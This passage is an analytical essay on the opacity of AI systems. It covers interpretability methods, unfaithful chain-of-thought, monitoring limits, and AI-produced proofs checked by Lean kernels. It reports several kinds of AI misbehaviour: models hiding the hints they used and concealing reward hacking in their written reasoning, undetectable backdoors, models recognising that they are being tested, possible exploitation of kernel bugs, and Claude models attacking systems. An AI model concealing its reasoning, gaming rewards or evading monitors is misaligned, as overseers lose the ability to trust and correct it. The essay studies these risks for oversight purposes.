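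Sullivan also imagines a medical program that is as opaque as COMPAS and, like COMPAS as she describes it, uses a person's postcode. In her example, people in one area have more cancer because of an old toxic waste site. A doctor can reasonably tell a patient that she is being offered extra screening because of where she lives. But a judge gives a prisoner a poor reason for refusing parole if he says that many people in the prisoner's area reoffend, since the prisoner wants to be judged on what he himself would do. The same opacity can therefore be acceptable in a clinic but not in a court.

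Sullivan writes about when a model can help people explain or understand something, and she says that her subject is not deployment. A hospital that only wants to find melanomas may not care whether its network explains them. It still needs evidence that the network's answers match the biopsies, so the external problem applies more directly to practical use than the internal one does.

### Matching the remedy and the role to the source

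An organisation that knows the source of a system's opacity could choose a remedy and a role as follows:

| Source of opacity or doubt | Who is affected | Remedy | Can people remove it fully? | What this implies for the system's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Customers, citizens and outside experts | Publish the system or let an auditor inspect it | Yes, although other opacity may remain | No lasting limit, but the owner should disclose before the system makes serious decisions |
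| Lack of technical skill | Anyone without the training | Teach people or give them an expert's help | Usually, if experts understand the system | Little limit, provided that people who want to contest a decision can get help |
| A learned rule that does not fit human concepts | Everyone, including the makers | Use a readable model, or methods that reveal part of the rule | Not for large networks with present methods | Explore; advise people who have other evidence; decide only where good tests are enough and nobody is owed the reasons |
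| Large or much-altered code | Programmers and the scientists who use it | Map the code, compare programs, rerun it with changes, or rewrite parts | Rarely, but people can trace many individual faults | Advise, or decide where people can check results independently |
| Unknown data or hardware faults in a run | Operators, investigators and people harmed by a mistake | Keep records and fit hardware that detects errors | Often, but not after the evidence has gone | Decide only if someone can investigate a mistake afterwards |
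| A question that no general procedure can settle | Every observer | Use a restricted kind of program, or add safeguards outside it | Not for the general question | Do not choose a role that depends on a guarantee nobody can give |
| Weak evidence linking the model to the world | Everyone who relies on the result | Do independent research on the subject | It depends on the subject | Explore until the evidence improves |

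The limits in the last column come from asking what people would need to catch a mistake or answer for a decision. Burrell, Creel and Sullivan do not propose them. Someone who thinks good results are enough for any role would object to the row on learned rules. Identifying the kind of opacity cannot settle that dispute alone, but it narrows it, because both sides should be able to agree about a secret loan model or a telescope without error detection.

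### Overlapping kinds and differences of degree

One system can be opaque in several ways at once. The teacher-scoring model IMPACT was both secret and complex, and publishing it might only have revealed how hard it was to follow. An organisation using such a system should list every source of opacity it finds and keep to the strictest limit that any of them calls for until a remedy works.

Secrecy also makes the other sources of opacity hard to diagnose. A company can say its model is too complex to explain, and outsiders without access to it cannot tell whether this is true. A regulator should therefore ask for access first and accept complexity as an excuse only after its own experts have examined the model.

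Companies may also say that explaining a system is impossible when it is only expensive. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, sets aside whether opacity is caused by physical reality or by a calculation of costs and benefits. A philosopher can leave that question open, but regulators need an answer because they can order a company to spend more on explanations but can't change what is physically possible.

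Some cases fit more than one of Creel's categories. She classifies the dumbbell pictures as run transparency because they revealed something about the training data. They also revealed that arms raise the network's score for "dumbbell". That is part of the network's rule, so it sounds like functional transparency. The overlap is awkward for the theory but matters little in practice, since the researchers would retrain the network on the same new pictures whichever label they preferred.

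Opacity also varies in degree. San Pedro argues that people may be able to reduce even essential opacity, though they cannot eliminate it. An organisation that knows only whether a system is opaque therefore lacks much of the information it needs.

The classification can accommodate this because each form of transparency can come in degrees. A hospital might have excellent records of every run, a rough idea of the network's rule, and no idea why particular units respond as they do. Nobody has a scale for comparing these. San Pedro leaves open whether degrees of opacity can be measured, so people will have to judge whether a system is transparent enough for a particular purpose.

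### Who should receive the explanation

Identifying the missing knowledge does not settle who ought to have it. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), Zednik starts from the idea that a system is opaque only to someone, never in itself. This conflicts with Alvarado's wording more than with his main point, because opacity can be one person's lack of knowledge and still be caused by the machine.

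Zednik considers a program that estimates the risk of lending to each applicant. The teller who enters the data needs to know *what* the program accepts and returns, for example that the year of birth goes before the day. The employee who makes the decision needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. An inspector wants to know *why* the program rates people as it does, including whether it has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. An applicant who is refused wants to know why she was refused. The engineers who maintain the program ask *how* it turns inputs into outputs and *where* in the system they should intervene.

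Several of these people would gain nothing from a list of weights. Zednik observes that the inspector and the applicant often need to know what facts about people the program has picked up, rather than details of its variables. One explanation will therefore rarely serve everyone. An explanation that fully satisfies a bank's engineers could still leave the applicant with no idea why the bank refused her.

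Zednik's scheme identifies what people need to perform their roles, but people are not always entitled to what they need. A map of the inputs that most affect a score would help a teller find a typing error, but it would also help a fraudster choose which entries to falsify. Deciding who should have the map requires an argument about what the bank owes each of them. Vredenburgh's account of informed self-advocacy provides such an argument for the applicant, who has to know what counted against her before she can correct it. The fraudster has no such claim, although the program is just as opaque to him.

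## How much opacity can be removed

An inspector who suspects that a loan program penalises applicants born abroad needs a way to check. Researchers have developed many methods for examining neural networks, and have also proved theorems about what some of these methods cannot do. Most of the theorems apply only to one kind of method, or to the hardest networks that anyone could construct. They do not prove that nobody can ever explain a large network, and they leave open how much people can learn about an ordinary one by other means.

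### How LIME and Shapley values work

Two popular kinds of post-hoc explanation give each input, or feature, a number for its part in a single result. One of them, LIME, slightly alters the original case to get nearby cases, then fits a simple model, a weighted sum, to the system's results for them, counting the closest cases most heavily. If the weight on an applicant's debt is −0.3, her score falls by about 0.3 for each extra unit of debt. This holds only for cases close to hers, and the analyst chooses how close.

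Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A program called SHAP applies them to models. Suppose a bank's model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10 percent and one woman's at 60 percent. She has large debts and has missed a payment. To find her risk with only the debts known, the program keeps her debts, fills in other applicants' payment records and averages the results. Suppose this gives 20 percent, and the missed payment alone gives 30 percent. The program then works out how many percentage points each fact adds, in each possible order:

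| Order | Debts add | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 10 | 40 |
| Missed payment first | 30 | 20 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

The two values add up to 50, which is the gap between her risk and the average. With 10 features, the program would have to evaluate 1,024 combinations of known and unknown facts. With the 130 features in COMPAS, there would be more than 10³⁹ combinations, so analysts calculate only a sample and get an approximate answer.

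The woman probably wants to know whether paying off some of her debts would lower her risk score. She cannot learn this from a Shapley value of 20 points, because it is calculated by comparing her with other applicants rather than with herself after a small change.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

People often use Shapley values to answer such questions anyway. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites researchers who studied cancer trials and took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The paper proves that this inference is unsafe.

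Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it gives the features add up to the difference between the result and the average. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the number it would get if its effect were the only one in the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up how fast the output changes along a path from a reference case, such as an all-black image, to the actual one.

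Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone, and both give a man 0.6 when their average score is 0.5. Completeness requires the contributions of all features to add up to the difference between his score and the average, so income is assigned +0.1 at both banks. But among people who earn about as much as he does, the score rises with income at one bank and falls at the other. He therefore cannot tell from the explanation "+0.1 for income" whether a pay rise would improve his score.

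Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the same can happen with any feature of a sufficiently flexible model. Suppose someone uses the numbers to test whether a model behaves in one way or another. The test's sensitivity is the chance that it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the chance that it raises no alarm when the behaviour is absent. The theorem is that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

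where each is measured on the model for which the test does worst. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the test is no better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary over some range around the case, that the reference data include cases outside that range, and that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces joined at bends. The last condition holds for ordinary neural networks but not for linear models, which SHAP describes correctly.

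The theorem is about the worst model, so it does not show that SHAP fails on the networks people use. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the explanations predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only nearby cases sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas a radiologist would ask about a whole shadow.

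This evidence is more damaging than Rudin's objection that an explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because here the explanations fail on the case they are supposed to explain. The results for Integrated Gradients also changed with the reference case. Analysts have no general way to know in advance which reference case is right, so two honest analysts could explain the same loan refusal differently.

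However, the theorem limits a kind of method and not what people can find out. An inspector who wants to know whether a network reacts to a watermark on an X-ray can alter the watermark and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if she tries n random values of one feature, she can detect an effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

without ever raising a false alarm. Here δ is how far she varies the feature, ε is the smallest change in the score that she cares about, and L is the steepest rate at which the score can change. If δ is 0.05, ε is 0.01 and L is 1, five runs give her a 92 percent chance. If the score could change 100 times as steeply, she would need about 630 runs.

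Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten pixels that may matter only in combination takes roughly 20,000 runs. At a hundredth of a second each, these would take 200 seconds. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could check every possible combination in a whole film. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation, which is small for anyone who already suspects the watermark.

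*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that explanations that give each feature its own number can also fail on very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It shows that giving one number to the whole group can succeed. For an X-ray, this would mean giving one number to a patch of the image instead of one to each pixel.

### The cost of finding a circuit

A list of important features does not show how a network gets from those features to a result. To learn that, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for some behaviour. The search is difficult because even a network of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible parts.

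Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, are intractable. Under the standard assumptions of computer science, any method that always finds the answer will need time that grows impractically fast with the size of the network in the hardest cases. Accepting an approximate answer often does not help, but some more modest questions can be answered in a reasonable time.

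These results also describe how much computation is needed in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many towns is intractable in the same sense, yet delivery firms plan good routes every day. Trained networks may likewise have regularities that make their circuits easier to find, and researchers are trying to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees in work such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

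Worst cases matter more when someone has a reason to create one. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest supplier could hide a fault in a model so that no feasible test would reveal it. A hospital that trusts its supplier can treat this risk as remote, but an army that buys software through several contractors may not be able to.

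### How much of a network people can read

Even with unlimited computing power, people would have to understand what the computer found. For years, researchers thought that individual neurons, the units of a network, were mostly unreadable. The best-known example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neuron for unrelated ones.

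Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, had helped to establish that view but rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that the neuron detects something the cat and the car have in common, and that researchers had misread it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) describes the common element as a pointed V shape, which also appears in foxes' faces and some flames. Cammarata also found that changing the network's design made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

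Language models also looked more readable. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction as a separate "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model.

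The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent exaggerates the progress because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* (2026), the two figures are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model both times. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7 percent figure. That is still a large improvement, though part of it may come from a looser standard for what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose.

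Researchers could also know what each neuron does without knowing what the network does. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in *Media Monitor* (2026), says researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. His figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, just as a person might know most words in a foreign language and be unable to follow a conversation.

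Reading every neuron would take far too long, just as reading every multiplication would, but only some neurons matter for any particular word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a technical paper in which Cammarata's colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of one model's specialised parts. The model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent. But a model with 40 such layers would still use 12,800 neurons to choose one word, and a person who spent one second on each would need more than three and a half hours.

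The problem is worse in larger models. Inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 percent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold.

This evidence supports the view that humans cannot survey every step. It also shows that this limit leaves much of the question open, because people rarely need every step. An inspector who asks about birthplace would be satisfied with a correct summary of a few hundred neurons, if researchers could reliably find the right ones and show that they had left out nothing important.

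### How researchers trace a language model's computation

Many researchers who accepted superposition tried to untangle networks with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of patterns of activity, called features, and represents the first network's state at any moment as a combination of a few features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". If every pair has a meaning, 1,000 neurons could represent 499,500 concepts.

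The method disappointed many of its users in 2024 and 2025. Different teams produced different lists of features for the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any text that conveyed awe. The autoencoder's descriptions of a model's state also left a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a language model working from these descriptions instead of the state itself usually performed like one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

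In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had not helped them detect harmful requests. They compared detectors built from an autoencoder's features with a much simpler tool, a linear probe. To build a probe, a researcher collects a network's activity on many harmful and harmless requests and finds the weighted sum of that activity that best separates the two. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, where the autoencoder-based detectors did noticeably worse. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. By December 2025, it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to methods it could test on practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

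Anthropic used related features to trace how Claude reaches particular answers. Its researchers built a more readable copy of parts of the model, ran it on one prompt, and calculated how strongly each feature influenced the others and the output word. They discarded weak connections and grouped similar features, which left a diagram of the main steps. They tested the diagram by changing features in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento".

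This is much better evidence than a plausible story about how the model works, because the experiment could have failed. But Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that tracing gave its researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are mostly successes, so they are a poor guide to what an accident investigator should expect, since she can't choose which prompt to trace.

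A later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), is an example of a good result. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer. They traced the fall to features for harm and refusal, which together stopped parts of the model from attending to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent, so that feature explains most of the effect, though the model still got about nine questions wrong.

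Some newer methods translate a network's activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information about the activations the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented that it was being tested, although its output didn't mention this.

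The training rewards a description if the second copy can use it to rebuild the numbers, whether or not the description is true in the ordinary sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods. An organisation that used the descriptions without such checks could be misled by fluent but wrong sentences, which are harder to doubt than a list of numbers.

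Anthropic's interpretability team has also stopped aiming mainly at a full understanding of how its models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring models for problems that their written output does not reveal. Lindsey attributes the change largely to urgent needs, so it is not an admission that full understanding is impossible. Still, two of the leading teams no longer make it their main goal, and a regulator should not plan on having it soon.

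### Whether written reasoning shows what drove an answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text accurately recorded how they reached the answer, it would remove much of their opacity without any study of their neurons.

Anthropic's tracing work includes a case in which Claude gave a false account of its own computation. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit exactly. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Claude gave this account after it had answered, so the case does not show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unreliable.

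In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model switched to option A when the hint was there, the hint had probably caused the change, and an accurate record of its reasoning would mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it had used only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

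In a further test, the researchers trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the task earned a high score. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Written reasoning still has some value despite these figures, and it should be most informative for long and difficult tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but a hard problem may take more steps than it can complete internally. It then has to write some of them out, much as a person needs paper for long division, and a reader can follow at least those steps.

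That advantage is shrinking as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that problems are harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, accepts that stronger models can do more of their reasoning internally, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, 2026). He adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning contains when asked. Kaplan still thinks people can catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if the systems that monitor models improve along with them.

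Opacity that comes from present methods can grow as well as shrink. If a bank's agency lets a language model decide cases because staff can read its reasoning, the agency should repeat its tests whenever it switches models.

### What narrow and broad questions cost

Probes take little computation because each one only adds up weighted numbers that the network has already calculated. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when an AI agent is cheating to get a high score, fast enough to check the agent as it works. These probes do not explain why the agent cheats. An organisation could use them on every output and reserve circuit tracing, which takes people hours, for the few cases that someone has to investigate.

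Schliesser doubts that investigating a failure afterwards will reveal much about its cause. When an aircraft crashes, engineers recover its flight recorder and reconstruct what happened, but language models have no equivalent, and it may be unclear which prompt or internal state caused a bad output. Anthropic's team has still begun such investigations, including into incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems. Operators could make these investigations easier by saving the exact model, its inputs and its random settings, so that investigators can rerun the case.

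People can remove much of the opacity when they have a specific question. A hospital can find out whether its network reacts to a watermark, and a developer can often build a detector for a known kind of cheating. Nobody can yet list everything a large network relies on, or show that it has no other serious fault. Doing so is logically possible for a particular network of fixed size. The obstacles are the number of parts people would have to understand, which is unlikely to fall, and the weakness of present methods, which are likely to improve.

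The theorems on feature attribution and circuits do not change that conclusion, because they are about worst cases. But in experiments on ordinary networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were nearly as unhelpful as the theory allows, so a bank does better to rerun its model with an input figure changed.

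## Whether checking the results makes opacity harmless in research

Nobody can yet list everything a large network relies on, but a scientist may not need the list if she can check the network's suggestions by other means. Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity is a problem chiefly when people treat a network's output as a finding. When the output only helps them choose what to investigate, the finding rests on the investigation. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream still has to test it, and if the tests succeed, nobody rejects the result because dreams are unreliable.

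### Ideas from a network and the evidence for them

Duede's best example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and an algebraic property called its signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. Guessing would have been right about 25 percent of the time, and the network was right about 78 percent of the time, so a connection probably existed. The mathematicians identified the three measurements that contributed most to its accuracy and used them to guess a formula. They then constructed knots that broke the formula, revised it, and proved the new version:

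|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of a knot K, the slope is calculated from the three measurements, vol and inj are two further geometric quantities, and c is a constant. The proof does not mention the network, so the theorem would still be true if the network's 78 percent turned out to be a mistake.

Duede's other example is less clear-cut. A network predicted where aftershocks follow earthquakes with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory (0.5 is guessing). Researchers compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found that three of them, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede holds that the improved theory can be justified without the network, because it fits established physics and predicts better than the old one. That is right as long as the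 researchers test the theory on real aftershocks. The theory's agreement with the network shows only what the network predicts, so if they offered that agreement as evidence about earthquakes, they would still be relying on the network.

Biologists do rely on a network in this way when they publish its prediction of a protein's shape as a result. Duede thinks they then need to examine the reasons behind the prediction, which opacity prevents. Computational reliabilists would accept the prediction if the network had a good record on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured. Duede's argument does not settle that dispute, so it supports using opaque systems to explore but leaves open whether anyone may believe or act on their output directly.

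### The four-colour theorem

Mathematics is the clearest test of Duede's view, because a correct proof settles a question however it was produced. According to the four-colour theorem, any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that regions sharing a border never have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 by reducing the problem to 1,834 cases. A computer took more than a month to check them, and no person could repeat that work by hand.

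According to Duede and Davey's *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who believed the theorem was relying on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true answers. Only experience can support that premise, so he concluded that mathematics had become an experimental science.

The philosopher Tyler Burge replied by comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician who uses a result she proved this morning relies on her memory, but her proof does not include a premise that her memory is reliable. Appel and Haken's program did what they would have done themselves, only faster, and they understood its method. Burge thought this entitled them to accept its answer unless they had reason to suspect a malfunction.

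Duede and Davey agree with Burge but point out that the reply does not cover neural networks. Suppose a network trained to recognise four-colourable maps had never been wrong and classified all 1,834 cases as four-colourable. Nobody would know what method it had used, so mathematicians would have strong evidence for the theorem but no proof.

Sometimes people can check an opaque system's answer directly. In the cap set problem, each point is a string of 0s, 1s and 2s, and the aim is to collect as many as possible without including three whose digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For strings of eight digits, the largest known collection had 496 points until programs written by a language model found one with 512. Any two points determine the third that would complete a forbidden trio, so a checker only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never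 in the collection.

When an answer is too long for people to check, Duede and Davey suggest making the opaque system write its proof as a series of small logical steps. A second program, whose method people understand, can then check every step. In their view, this gives people mathematical knowledge even if they cannot follow the proof or understand the system that found it.

### How a small program checked 17 million lines

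The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that computers can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

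Lean works in two stages, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains. A large program first translates the code, including its shortcuts, into a very simple logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translation step by step. For example, if the kernel has already accepted "n is even" and "if n is even, then n² is even", it will accept "n² is even". The check does not depend on why anyone wanted that step. A mistake in the large program cannot get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks everything that program produces.

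A longer proof takes more time and memory to check. Even so, one version of the kernel checked the Riemann proof in 28 minutes on a powerful computer.

People are not always better than computers at checking proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only "99 percent" sure that it was correct. Hales then led a project to have a computer check it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 work-years, mostly because people had to write out the steps by hand. AI now writes out such steps much faster, and Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

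### What mathematicians still have to trust

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes some statement, but people have to make sure it is the statement they meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean accidentally allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it could pass. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because a valid proof could pass without proving the real theorem.

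For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk is very small. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone had a proof. That statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the Lean and Mathlib communities' announcement certifying the proof on 21 November. The communities had used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly the library's statement.

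Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

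People also have to trust the kernel, and researchers found bugs in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026. Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and this proof under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

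This arrangement looks circular, since Claude also found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) mentions a worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of finding a real proof, though he had never seen one do so unless asked. But several kernels accepted the Riemann proof, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). However, de Moura warns that the current way of running extra kernels will not scale to the billion-line libraries some people are proposing.

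Tymoczko was therefore right that mathematicians depend on equipment, but they can make the risk from it tiny. The same few kernels check every proof, so making them more reliable benefits all of mathematics. A neural network that reads X-rays cannot have a checker like this, because nobody can write down a short list of rules for deciding whether a shadow is a tumour.

### A proof that nobody fully understands

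Checking the proof with the kernels established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it gave nobody an understanding of why. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had not released his ordinary-language paper, which ran to about 60,000 pages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as admitting he had not yet "mastered a massive neighbourhood" of the surrounding mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

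Some of this opacity may come from length alone, since Alpöge said most of the proof was probably unnecessary. But even a short proof can be hard to understand, because someone may read every line without seeing the main idea.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, expects understanding the proof to be "arduous". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute explains that the principles behind its prize rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. It is reasonable to want these separately, because a mathematician whose own theorem depends on the Riemann hypothesis can now rely on it, while one who hoped the proof would supply methods for other problems has to wait until people can explain it.

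### Checking a drug takes years

Medicine has no equivalent of the kernel, so checking an idea can take far longer than producing it. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein, TNIK, as a target for treating a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks the protein. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial of the drug in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than before, on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the results were encouraging but far from conclusive. A Phase 3 trial, the large kind that regulators usually require before approval, began only in 2026.

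Rentosertib fits Duede's argument, because the trials measure patients' lung function and their results do not depend on why the AI chose TNIK. But opacity still matters here, because testing a bad drug can waste years and harm volunteers, which is much worse than wasting some computer time on a bad suggestion in mathematics. A company therefore has good reason to ask why a system proposed a drug before testing it on people, although London showed that plausible explanations often turn out to be wrong.

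Trials also provide no evidence about the drugs that the system ranked too low for anyone to test, so Insilico may never find out whether one of them would have worked better than rentosertib.

### Mistakes that nobody can see

This problem is extreme at the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together. It produces about 600 million events a second, far more than computers can store, so a filter keeps about 100 of them and permanently discards the rest. Nobody can later examine an event that the filter wrongly discarded, even though its role seems exploratory because it only chooses what physicists will study.

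Any filter loses data, even one that people can read. But if a filter keeps only events above a certain energy, physicists know which events are missing and can allow for them. If an opaque network selects the events, they may not know what kinds they are losing. This helps explain why, as Creel reports, some physicists have objected to an opaque filter.

Physicists can test a filter on simulated events, but only on the kinds they think to simulate, and the most exciting discovery might be one that nobody predicted. They can also keep some events at random. Suppose the filter wrongly discards one important event every second, and physicists keep ten random events a second. Their sample would include one of the filter's mistakes about once every two years.

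A search for asteroids in old pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope was much safer. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* recounts that volunteers first found 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used their work to train a network. The network then proposed 2,487 new trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701 by looking at them. Almost a third of the proposed trails failed this check, which did little harm because nobody had relied on them. The check could not reveal the trails that the network had missed, but the pictures are still in the archive, so researchers can search them again with a better method.

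### When the check depends on the same simulations

A check is much less reassuring if it shares the system's assumptions. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, collects only sparse data about black holes, and many different pictures fit the data. Its scientists therefore made images with several methods and trusted only the features on which the methods agreed, such as a bright ring. They did not trust the positions of bright spots on the ring, which varied with the method. These images do not depend on opaque simulations.

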